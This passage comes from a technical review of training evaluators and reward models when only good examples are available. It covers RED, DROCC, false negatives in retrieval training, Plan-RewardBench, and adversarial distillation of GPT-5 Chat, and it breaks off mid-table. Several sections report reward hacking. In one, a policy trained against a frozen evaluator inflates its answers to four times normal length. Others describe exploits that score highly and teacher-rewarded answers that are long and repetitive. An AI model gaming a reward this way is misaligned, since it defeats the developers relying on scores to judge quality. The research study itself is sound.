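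The largest difference came from a driving simulation with a single human demonstration, in which all policies started from behavioral cloning. RED drove an average distance of 4,825 without a collision on a track of length 7,485, compared with 795 for GAIL and 1,033 for behavioral cloning alone. GAIL often lost its ability to avoid an obstacle after an evaluator update. But RED also had an extra penalty for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state, and the comparison doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of the fixed reward.

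The expert's behavior can also make the reward uninformative. If the expert acts randomly enough to try every action in every state, then with enough data all of those actions become familiar and get the same reward. Wang and colleagues respond that behavioral cloning should work with that much data. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that RED performs worse when it has too little data.

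*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that RED can perform poorly when the starting policy behaves very differently from the expert. It modifies RED to estimate the distribution of the policy's outputs as well as the expert's, which encourages exploration early in training.

### DROCC: searching for negatives near the positives

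Goyal and colleagues prevent collapse with Deep Robust One-Class Classification (DROCC), which generates negatives from the positives. They assume that the positives densely cover a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, so most points farther than a small radius r from every known positive should be bad.

For each positive x, the method looks for the point x′ that the network most strongly mistakes for a positive, at a distance between r and γr. It starts from a random point, changes it in several small steps that raise the network's score, and moves it back into the allowed range whenever it leaves. The network then minimizes

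sum over positives of [loss for calling x bad + λ × loss for calling x′ good] + a penalty on large weights

A collapsed network would do badly on this loss because it couldn't tell x from x′.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a detector on one class at a time and measured how well it separated that class from the other nine. Averaging the AUC over the ten classes gives:

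| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 59.5% |
| One-class SVM | 64.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% |
| DROCC with random negatives | 69.3% |
| DROCC | 74.2% |

Chance performance is 50%. The version with random negatives picks a random point in the allowed range instead of searching for the hardest one. Without the search, DROCC keeps about half of its lead over Deep SVDD, so nearby negatives help even when they aren't especially hard.

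A different choice of negatives can work even better. GEOM, an earlier method by Izhak Golan and Ran El-Yaniv, trains a network to recognize how an image has been flipped, shifted or rotated, and treats an image as normal if the network succeeds. In the comparison by Goyal and colleagues, GEOM averaged 86% on the original photographs and DROCC averaged 74%. GEOM's advantage depended on the normal images having a usual orientation. When Goyal and colleagues added flips and small rotations to the data, GEOM fell to 69% and DROCC to 72%.

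### Which good examples the distance rule rejects

DROCC treats a point as bad if it is far enough from a known positive, so it can label a good example in the search range as negative. The original definition requires a generated negative, x′, to be at least r from every positive in the training data. Checking all those distances takes too long, so in practice DROCC checks only the distance from one positive, x, and x′ can end up next to another.

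Goyal and colleagues report that in practice the search didn't produce good examples. As a precaution, they also give generated negatives a lower weight, but for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes they set this weight, λ, to 1, the same as for the positives. The risk of generating good examples may also grow as the network improves, because the search looks for high-scoring points, and a network that has learned what the positives have in common will score unfamiliar good examples highly.

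If the radius is too large, the detector accepts too much, and if it is too small, the boundary lies so close to the positives that the network overfits or becomes difficult to train. Goyal and colleagues suggest starting near √d/2, where d is the number of input values, or about 28 for CIFAR-10. They ended up using values from 8 for airplanes and cars to 40 for birds.

A developer needs known negatives to choose the radius by how well the detector separates the two classes. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024), which applies DROCC to particle collisions, trains only on ordinary events but tunes the settings using examples of the signals the detector is meant to find. A developer who leaves negatives out of training can therefore still use them in tuning.

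No radius can reliably separate good answers from bad ones if distance doesn't reflect quality. Suppose a correct solution to a math problem uses a different method from the demonstration and is at a distance of 3 from it, while a copy of the demonstration with one wrong digit is at 0.5. Any radius large enough to accept the new solution also accepts the copy. Goyal and colleagues ran tests on tables, images, audio and other time series, but not on text, where small changes can easily make an answer wrong.

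The DROCC paper reports a related failure in a synthetic dataset with two useful dimensions and eight of random noise. The noise required a large radius, which made the boundary inaccurate. An extended version of DROCC fixed this by using some labeled negatives to learn which dimensions matter.

Goyal and colleagues also tested what generated negatives add when real negatives are available. They trained detectors to accept handwritten zeros and reject handwritten ones, then included zeros with half of their pixels missing in the test as additional negatives. With false positives limited to 3%, an ordinary classifier, which had only needed to learn what distinguishes zeros from ones, recognized 54% of the true zeros. Adding DROCC's generated negatives raised this to 98.2%, and the extended version reached 99.4%.

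### Learning to answer from correct examples

Detectors trained on good examples alone assume that other good outputs will resemble those examples. Theorists have recently studied what a learner can achieve from correct examples when a question has many correct answers.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that is shown one correct answer to each training question. On new questions, it only has to give a correct answer, and doesn't need to match how often experts give each one. The paper assumes that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a known, finite set of candidates.

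Fitting the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, as in supervised fine-tuning, can fail even when there are only two candidate rules for which answers are correct. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One rule accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first rule is true, every demonstration shows 0, which fits both rules. A policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly can still answer 1 on questions it hasn't seen. This failure requires a very flexible set of policies, because policies in a restricted set might have to give the same answer to similar questions.

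The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Give the answer with the largest total weight among the rules that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstration, and remove every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer.
4. Leave the other weights unchanged.

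The learner makes few mistakes even though it receives no feedback on whether its answers are correct. Its answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration did, so the weight added in step 3 can't exceed the weight removed in step 2, and the total never grows. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which reaches 2^M after M mistakes. That weight can't exceed the number of rules at the start, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules.

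Like the adversarial training loop, this learner treats its own answers as suspect, but it never removes a rule because it accepts them. So if the learner answers correctly in a way that no expert has shown, the true rule keeps its weight.

The guarantee doesn't yet lead to a practical method. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate rule, and for neural networks the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the candidates are all the networks with 32-bit parameters, the error bound is also informative only with hundreds of demonstrations per parameter. The demonstrations can be imperfect, but then the learner needs more of them, and the goal is only to match the expert's accuracy.

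The example with two rules also shows why learning to answer is easier than learning to judge. A learner that always answers 0 is correct under both rules. But if every demonstration shows 0, the learner cannot tell whether 1 is also acceptable, no matter how many demonstrations it sees. Joshi and colleagues conclude that recovering the true reward from demonstrations alone is impossible in general, even where learning a good policy is possible.

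### Detecting another model's errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines the task of judging directly. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. The detector receives true statements one at a time and must decide whether a model ever produces a false one. The set of all true statements is one of a countable list of candidate sets, which can be infinite. The detector can check which statements belong to each candidate and which ones the model produces. It succeeds if its verdict is correct from some point on.

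Detection from good examples alone is provably possible exactly when a learner could identify the true set from the same examples. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can do this if and only if every candidate set has a finite group of members that no smaller candidate within that set fully contains. Few infinite collections meet this condition.

A classic kind of counterexample shows the difficulty. Number the possible statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model produces all of them. The detector first receives statement 1 repeatedly as a true example. If no other statement is true, the model hallucinates, so a working detector must eventually report hallucination. When it does, statement 2 appears and repeats until the detector reports hallucination again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement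 eventually appears, so all of them are true and the detector was wrong infinitely many times.

True statements can rule out a candidate that rejects one of them, but they cannot rule out a candidate that accepts them all and some false ones too. Deep SVDD's collapse has the same cause, since a detector that accepts everything fits any set of positive examples.

Labeled errors remove the obstacle. If the detector is eventually given every possible statement with a correct true or false label, it can check whether the model produces any that are labeled false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection and see the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback.

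The result gives less support to labeling all of a policy's outputs as bad, because the proof requires every label to be correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some negative examples are mislabeled. Their model also has no prompts, no limit on computation and no deadline, so it doesn't indicate how many labeled errors a real detector would need.

The possibility result for answering is compatible with the impossibility result for detection because a policy can keep to answers that are safe under every remaining rule, while a detector has to judge whatever another model produces. Similarly, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner given only examples can eventually generate new members of any infinite set in a countable collection, even when it can't identify the set.

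Judging is also hard for different reasons in the two papers. Karbasi and colleagues assume that every true statement eventually appears, but there are infinitely many candidates. With finitely many, their detector would always succeed eventually. Joshi and colleagues allow only finitely many candidates, but the experts may never show some of the correct answers. A reward model with a fixed set of positives is closer to this second case.

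Whether rejecting a good answer does harm therefore depends on what the evaluator is for. An evaluator that only guides a policy can safely reject G2, as long as it accepts G1 and the policy can learn to produce G1. RED needed a head start on HalfCheetah and Ant, which suggests that a policy can't always find the accepted region by itself. If the evaluator has to measure how many of the policy's answers are correct, every rejected G2 is an error.

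## Search engines: hard negatives that turn out to be correct answers

A modern search system starts with a retriever, a model that finds the passages most likely to answer a question. Its training data usually includes one passage labeled relevant for each question, and engineers choose a few negatives from the millions of other passages in the collection. Some of those negatives also answer the question. Researchers have been able to measure how often this happens because a person can read a passage and check.

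A common training set is MS MARCO, which Microsoft built from questions that people typed into Bing. It has 8.8 million passages and an average of 1.1 labeled positives per question. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators saw only a few passages per question, chosen by an earlier search system, and marked the relevant ones. Nobody judged the other passages, but training treats them as negatives.

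### Why high-scoring negatives dominate learning

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, describe the usual design, a dual encoder. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers and another does the same for each passage. The score s is the dot product of the two lists, which is large when they point in similar directions. Training minimizes the contrastive loss:

contrastive loss = −log [e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + sum over negatives of e^(sⱼ))]

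Here s⁺ is the score of the labeled passage and sⱼ is the score of negative j. With a single negative, this is the pairwise loss used for reward models. Its derivative with respect to sⱼ is

e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s⁺) + sum over all negatives of e^(s))

A training step pushes down the scores of the negatives, and each extra point of score multiplies the push on a negative by e, or about 2.72. Suppose the labeled passage scores 5 and four negatives score 4, 1, 0 and −1. The pushes on the negatives are 0.264, 0.013, 0.005 and 0.002, so the top negative receives 93% of the total. If the top negative is actually a correct answer, nearly all of the downward push is a mistake.

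Engineers want hard negatives because of the same arithmetic. A random passage about an unrelated subject scores so low that the network learns almost nothing from it.

### Mining negatives with the model in training

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong et al., 2020) compared random negatives and negatives from BM25, an older search method based on matching words, with the 100 negatives that the trained retriever scored highest for each test question. The overlap was 0% for random negatives and 15% for BM25 negatives.

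Their method, ANCE, uses the retriever itself to find negatives:

1. Encode every passage in the collection with a recent version of the retriever.
2. For each training question, find the 200 passages with the highest scores and leave out the labeled positive.
3. Draw one of the rest at random as the negative.
4. Train on these negatives while other processors encode the collection again, and switch to the new encodings every 10,000 batches.

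The table shows accuracy on MS MARCO, measured by MRR@10 and multiplied by 100. MRR@10 is the average score across questions. A question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on, or 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten.

| Source of negatives | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Random | 26.1 |
| BM25 | 29.9 |
| BM25 and random | 31.1 |
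| ANCE | 33.0 |

ANCE's negatives also produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than those from random negatives. An earlier method, in *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (2019), mined negatives in rounds. Each round added every candidate that the model ranked above the correct one, and the method kept the negatives from earlier rounds, much like a replay pool.

ANCE resembles the adversarial training loop because its negatives change as the model learns. But its retriever searches a fixed collection, while a policy writes new outputs that can improve without limit.

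### How many of the top passages are relevant

Qu and colleagues manually checked the top-ranked unlabeled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were "actually positives or highly relevant". They don't report how many passages they checked, or how many were positives and how many were only highly relevant. Their introduction calls the full 70% positives, and later papers have repeated that stronger claim.

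One of their examples shows why the difference matters. For the question of how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked passage converts 0.005 megahertz to 5 kilohertz. A reader has to do some arithmetic to get the answer from it.

To remove such passages, they trained a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and the passage together. It is more accurate than a dual encoder but far too slow to run on the whole collection for every search. They kept a top-ranked passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder gave it a score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on MS MARCO was large:

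| Training negatives | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Other questions' positives | 33.3 |
| With unfiltered hard negatives | 26.0 |
| With filtered hard negatives | 36.4 |

Compared with using no hard negatives, adding unfiltered ones lowered the score by 7.3 points, and adding filtered ones raised it by 3.1. The cross-encoder learned from the same incomplete labels, but its negatives came from the top 1,000 passages, where the share of relevant passages is presumably much lower than at the very top.

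Other experiments found less harm from false negatives. ANCE used no filter and still did better than training on random negatives, possibly because it draws its negatives from the top 200 results. *Condenser* (2021) reports gains from unfiltered hard negatives too. It notes that this contradicts *RocketQA* and attributes the difference to a better retriever having chosen the negatives. It also estimates that filtering with a cross-encoder takes thousands of times as much computation as the mining itself. False negatives therefore don't always outweigh the benefit of hard examples, but no one has shown how to predict when they will.

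### Why the risk rises with the score

Suppose that one unlabeled passage in 1,000 is relevant to a question. Suppose also that the retriever is good enough for its score to equal the logarithm of the density ratio between relevant and irrelevant passages. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passage with score s is relevant are

(1 / 999) × e^s

| Score | Chance that the passage is relevant | Push from the contrastive loss, relative to a score of 0 |
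|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 55 |
| 6 | 29% | 403 |
| 8 | 75% | 2,981 |

Raising a negative's score by one point multiplies both its push on the model during training and the odds that it is a false negative by 2.72. So the negatives that affect training most are also the most likely to be mislabeled. Real scores aren't exact log-ratios, but the cross-encoder in *RocketQA* did remove a larger share of passages as likely false negatives near the top of the ranking.

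In *NV-Retriever*, Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge the mined negatives in three training sets and found that the share of false negatives generally grew with the number of passages to search. The share was 38.8% for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and 47% for questions from the Stack Exchange forums.

Data preparation can create more false negatives. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish retriever trained on documents split into passages. A second passage from the same document often ranks near the top for the same title, but only one of the two is labeled positive.

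### Thresholds relative to the positive

Moreira and colleagues looked for a filter that needs less computation than a cross-encoder. One existing rule skips the ten highest-ranked passages, and another discards every passage that scores above a fixed number, such as 0.7. Their own rule discards any candidate that scores more than 95% as high as the labeled positive for the same question.

If the positive scores 0.80 for one question and 0.60 for another, the relative rule sets the limits at 0.76 and 0.57. A fixed limit of 0.70 would discard useful negatives for the first question and keep passages that score higher than the known answer for the second.

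They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each rule and tested it on 15 retrieval datasets. The measure, NDCG@10, gives more credit for relevant results near the top of the first ten, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Rule for choosing negatives | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring passages, unfiltered | 51.4 |
| Skip the top ten | 54.7 |
| Fixed limit of 0.7 | 55.8 |
| Positive's score minus 0.05 | 59.8 |
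| 95% of the positive's score | 60.6 |

Relative thresholds cut the number of false negatives, as judged by the language model, by 57% on Natural Questions and 50% on Stack Exchange, leaving about 17% and 24% of the negatives mislabeled. A stricter threshold would remove more of them, but in tests a limit below 95% reduced accuracy because the remaining negatives were too easy. The 95% rule is still used, for example in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which retrieves images of document pages.

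The percentage rule can't be applied directly to a reward model, because adding a constant to all the scores changes which outputs the rule discards. If a positive scores 2 and a policy output scores 1.95, the rule discards the output. If both scores drop by 10, to −8 and −8.05, the rule keeps the output. The version with a fixed margin doesn't have this problem and was nearly as accurate.

A larger difficulty is that a high score means something different in search than in reward modeling. Nobody wrote the passages in MS MARCO to fool the retriever, so a passage that scores above the known answer is probably relevant. A policy's highest-scoring outputs can include exploits as well as correct answers. Discarding negatives that score above a threshold would remove both, so the exploits would go unpenalized.

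### Correcting the loss instead of the data

In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) keep all the negatives and correct for the false ones on average. They mostly work with unlabeled images. The positive is a distorted copy of an image, and the negatives are other random images, some of which show the same kind of object.

Their correction uses the same mixture equation as positive-unlabeled learning. If η is the share of false negatives, the mean of e^s over the true negatives is

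[mean over all negatives of e^s − η × mean over positives of e^s] / (1 − η)

The debiased loss multiplies this estimate by the number of negatives and uses the result in place of the sum in the contrastive loss. For example, with η = 0.1, a mean of 1.5 over all negatives and a mean of 5 over positives, the estimate is (1.5 − 0.1 × 5) / 0.9, or about 1.11. Like the non-negative estimator, the method keeps the estimate from falling below the lowest value the true mean could have.

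The debiased loss improved classification accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on STL10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On a set with 100 classes, where only about 1% of random negatives belong to the same class as the example they are compared with, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. The loss also improved results on four of six sentence tasks.

Because the correction doesn't identify which negatives are false, the loss still lowers the score of each false one. It compensates by raising the known positive's score more strongly, which helps only if the network has learned what the positive and the false negatives have in common.

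In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) favor hard negatives by multiplying each negative's weight by e^(βs), where β sets the strength of the preference. When β is 0, the method is the debiased loss. In the earlier example with negatives at 4, 1, 0 and −1, setting β to 1 raises the top negative's share of the total from 93% to 99.7%. They report better results on images, graphs and text, but acknowledge that false negatives do more damage as β grows, because the hardest examples are the most likely to share the positive's label.

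Their formula also corrects only part of this problem. It subtracts the same share, η, at every value of β, but weighting by score increases the share of false negatives. If η is 0.1 and the average weight is 5 for false negatives and 1 for true negatives, false negatives make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of the weighted data, but the formula still subtracts only 10%.

### Semi-hard negatives and collapse

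Very hard negatives can cause trouble even when every label is right. *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system, maps each photograph to a point so that photographs of the same person end up close together. Training uses an anchor photograph, a positive of the same person and a negative of someone else, and minimizes

max{0, squared distance to positive − squared distance to negative + α}

The margin α is how much farther away the negative should be than the positive. Suppose α is 0.2, the squared distance to the positive is 0.5, and the squared distance to the hardest negative is 0.3. The loss is then 0.4. If the network maps every photograph to the same point, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.2. When most triplets are this hard, the network can lower its loss by collapsing in this way, as a one-class detector does when it accepts everything.

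*FaceNet* avoids this by using semi-hard negatives. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) describes these as farther from the anchor than the positive is, but still close to the anchor. A semi-hard negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, so collapsing would raise the loss. *FaceNet* needed batches of about 1,800 images to find enough of these negatives.

Search engineers have similarly compromised by using negatives of moderate difficulty. According to *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020), models trained only on hard negatives did no better than models trained on random ones, and Facebook used semi-hard negatives. A survey, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), describes SimANS, a method that picks negatives ranked near the positive and moderately similar to the question. These negatives are informative and less likely to be correct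 answers mislabeled as negatives.

### Relabeling false negatives as positives

Thakur and colleagues use two language models to correct the labels. They give OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each question with its positives and hard negatives, and it flags negatives that look relevant. The larger GPT-4o then checks the flagged cases.

They state that up to 56% of MS MARCO's training questions have at least one false negative, but the counts in their table, 326,301 out of 485,823, come to 67%. In the same table, the share is 33% for Natural Questions and 3% for a set of scientific papers. The share of hard negatives that are false is lower, because each MS MARCO question has 25 hard negatives on average, and 58% of the affected questions across all the datasets had only one false negative.

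The table shows NDCG@10 for three ways of using the corrections, with a retriever of 110 million parameters and one of 7 billion. The last two columns cover seven test datasets that had no counterpart in training.

| Treatment of false negatives | Small model, all 16 datasets | Small model, 7 new datasets | Large model, 7 new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 50.8 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Drop the whole question | 50.6 | 42.3 | – |
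| Drop only the false negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| Relabel them as positives | 51.5 | 44.5 | 45.4 |

Relabeling the false negatives as positives worked best for both models, while dropping them made the large model slightly worse on new datasets. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the added positives. Human confirmations helped the robot success classifiers in the same way.

The new labels are far from perfect. GPT-4o and human judges both labeled 670 pairs, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a question asking which of two named magazines is about food, GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. Training on the new labels still improved the retriever.

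Thakur and colleagues also tested whether cross-encoders could find the same false negatives. The best of six recovered about 64% of them on one dataset and 53% on another. The researchers suspect that the cross-encoders had trained on the same faulty labels. That problem would also limit any evaluator that filters its own negatives. *ARHN* (2026) relabels hard negatives with open models instead, which could make it practical for larger datasets.

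Relabeling is worthwhile in search because GPT-4o is too slow and expensive to run on millions of passages for every query. A reward model scores only the policy's outputs, so a developer with a reliable judge might use the judge's scores directly as the reward. Relabeling would be worthwhile if the judge had to check only a small share of the outputs, such as those the reward model scores highest.

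### Building negatives with known damage

A developer can also make a bad example by deliberately damaging a good output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for part of Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, which tests evaluators on AI agents that use tools such as search or booking services. Each of its 1,171 test cases gives the evaluator two trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and the evaluator has to pick the better one.

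About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models. Another 22% come from edits by language models and 8% from fixed rules. The rules introduce errors such as dropping one of the user's requirements, changing a budget or repeating a failed tool call without fixing it.

To make a minimal edit, a language model takes one of the highest-scoring trajectories and changes a little of the agent's text to introduce one specific flaw, leaving the recorded tool calls and results as they were. For example, if a user moved a trip from Friday to Saturday, the agent in the edited version might still recommend the Friday train. The edited version reads almost exactly like the original, so an evaluator can't reject it for its style or length.

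The designers know what they meant to damage, but an edit can miss its target or turn out to be harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore had three language models score every trajectory, discarded cases that stayed ambiguous, and ran a separate comparison of each final pair. None of the judging models had generated any of the trajectories. Two people also judged 291 pairs independently, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across task types.

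The best evaluator, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% across the benchmark's seven categories, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters reached 69.2%. Evaluators often preferred agents that completed the user's original request after the user had changed it, and they rewarded unnecessary tool calls and pointless retries. The averages combine all three sources of trajectories, so they don't show how well evaluators detect deliberate damage alone.

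In most categories, the better and worse trajectories were about the same length. In the hard single-turn planning tasks, for example, the better ones averaged 4,340 tokens and the worse ones 4,355. But in the 51 safety cases, the worse trajectories were nearly twice as long, so a preference for short answers would help identify the better ones.

Wang and colleagues also propose their method as a way to make training data. Minimal edits that damage good answers would suit an evaluator with fixed positives, because the damaged copies stay bad however much the policy improves. Each copy also shares most of its text with the original, so the evaluator has fewer cues for telling them apart by source, although it could still learn to recognize traces of the editing model. The edits cover only flaws the designers thought of, whereas a policy trained to attack the evaluator can find others.

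## Distilling GPT-5 Chat: a discriminator whose negatives keep changing

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. When the larger model is a commercial product such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, developers can collect its answers but can't see the probabilities behind them. Those answers are a fixed set of positives, and the small model's own answers can serve as negatives.

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft developed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) for this case. Their positives are GPT-5 Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The policies are five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

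### Warming up the policy and the evaluator together

The evaluator starts as a copy of the policy with an extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a score. Training then has two stages:

1. **Warmup (one pass through the data).** The policy fine-tunes on GPT-5 Chat's answers. Meanwhile, the evaluator learns with the pairwise loss to score those answers above the policy's.
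2. **Adversarial training (two passes).** The two models then train against each other in the usual loop, with GRPO and eight policy answers to each prompt.

To measure quality, Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each test prompt, then rate both that answer and the policy's from 1 to 10. The score is the policy's percentage of the combined rating, so 50 means the policy matched GPT-4o. The table shows what each half of the warmup contributed for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

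| Training | LMSYS test prompts | Three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the policy's warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the evaluator's warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Skipping the evaluator's warmup did more harm than skipping the policy's, and left GAD slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator lagging behind the policy, which keeps it from giving informative feedback. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter policy with a stronger, 7-billion-parameter evaluator lowered the policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

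### Results on chat and on mathematics

On the LMSYS test prompts, GAD beat fine-tuning for all five models. GPT-5 Chat itself scored 51.7, with answers averaging 329 tokens.

| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuning only | GAD | Length of GAD answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
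| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

Human raters also favored GAD. In almost all comparisons, they preferred its answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

A small difference in score on this scale can correspond to a large difference in win rate. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, repeated the training of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and used a different judge. GPT-5 Chat scored 51.2 and the trained model 48.4, but their win rates against the reference answers were 53% and 25%. They also found that GAD beat fine-tuning on three of four small models and fell slightly behind it on the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters.

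GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer than GPT-5 Chat's, while the fine-tuned models stayed close to its length. This complicates the comparison because automatic judges often favor longer answers. An ideal evaluator would have penalized this difference. For each model, Chi and colleagues also considered only the saved versions whose answers had an acceptable length and chose the one with the highest judge score, so the evaluator wasn't the only control on length.

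GAD helped much less in mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition. GAD raised accuracy from 24.2% to 27.5%. When GPT-5.2 instead gave each answer a single score, accuracy reached 62.5%. It reached 65.0% when GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist by comparing its own answers with the policy's, then graded each of the policy's answers against it.

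GPT-5.2 is a far more capable evaluator than a copy of a small policy, so the gap doesn't come from GAD's labels alone. But Hong and colleagues also tested the effect of knowing an answer's source, which is the only thing GAD's evaluator learns from. Their grader normally doesn't see the source, and revealing it cut accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%.

### Freezing the evaluator

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the evaluator has to keep learning. They fine-tuned the policy for one pass, then held it fixed while they trained the evaluator on the policy's answers for two passes. Then they froze the evaluator and trained the policy against it.

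With the evaluator frozen, the policy was hacking the reward after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, four times GPT-5 Chat's average. The evaluator had learned to separate GPT-5 Chat's answers from those of a fine-tuned policy that wrote at a similar length, so nothing in its data showed that a 1,300-token answer was bad. Under the usual procedure, in which the evaluator keeps training, answers showed no such growth through the end of the run.

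The result agrees with the length experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, this time with a large neural network as the evaluator. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another kind of fixed scorer, a teacher model whose probabilities provide the reward. The paper ranks the policy's answers from before training by the advantage the teacher gives them. The top-ranked answers were almost never correct, and they were longer and more repetitive than the rest. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

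### Nearly equal scores within a group

Updating the evaluator doesn't fix a weakness in the pairwise loss. GRPO learns from score differences among the policy's answers to one prompt, but the loss only compares each of them with GPT-5 Chat's answer. Suppose GPT-5 Chat's answer scores 2 and two policy answers average 0. The loss is 0.127 if both policy answers score 0, but 0.181 if they score 1 and −1. Cui and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss for a given average is lowest when all the policy's answers score the same.

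This is consistent with the density-ratio result. An ideal evaluator gives the policy's answers different scores because some of them are also common among the positives. With one positive per prompt, a full-length answer almost never appears among both the positives and the policy's answers, so the evaluator has to learn the differences from other prompts.

In their run of GAD, about 8.5% of groups had nearly flat scores, with less than 15% of the typical spread. GRPO magnifies small errors most in these groups. Their share stayed the same throughout training.

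Cui and colleagues add a second loss that spreads the eight scores toward the spacing of a bell curve, then exaggerate the larger differences before GRPO uses the scores. This reduced flat groups to less than 2%, all of them groups of eight identical answers, and raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 48.4 to 50.2. But the added loss pushes the evaluator toward the same spread of scores even when all eight answers are equally good.

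### Why the evaluator forgets

GAD trains its evaluator using only the policy's latest answers as negatives. Ma and colleagues, at Meta, argue that this makes the evaluator forget earlier failures. In their hypothetical example, the policy first hallucinates, and the evaluator learns to score hallucinations low. The policy then switches to unhelpful refusals, so the hallucinations disappear from the negatives. Later updates can undo what the evaluator learned about them, and the policy can go back to hallucinating.

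Their remedy is a replay pool of 4,096 comparisons, each containing a prompt, GPT-5 Chat's answer and an earlier answer by the policy. Once full, the pool supplies half of the 256 comparisons in each evaluator batch. These replace fresh comparisons, so the evaluator needs no extra computation. GRPO still updates the policy only on its new answers.

The method comes from image generation. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016), Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues at Apple trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like photographs. The network could bring back visual flaws that the discriminator no longer detected, so they took half of each batch of generated images from a store of earlier ones. They reasoned that every image the network has ever produced is fake, so the label stays correct. The label "written by the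 policy" also stays correct for old answers, but a label that means "worse than GPT-5 Chat's answer" could be wrong.

The two pools also keep old examples for different lengths of time. Shrivastava and colleagues replaced stored images at random, so a few could stay in the pool for a long time. Ma and colleagues' pool drops its oldest comparisons as new ones arrive, and it reaches back only 16 steps in an adversarial stage of 748 steps.

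### The pool in the three-answer example

In the opening example, the policy mostly gave the bad answer B in round 1 and the good but rare answer G2 in round 2. Suppose the evaluator in round 2 takes half its negatives from each round. The last two columns show GRPO advantages for a group with one G1, eight G2s and one B.

| Output | Share of negatives, both rounds | Score, round 2 only | Score, both rounds | Advantage, round 2 only | Advantage, both rounds |
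|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (good, common) | 0.10 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| G2 (good, rare) | 0.45 | −2.08 | −1.50 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
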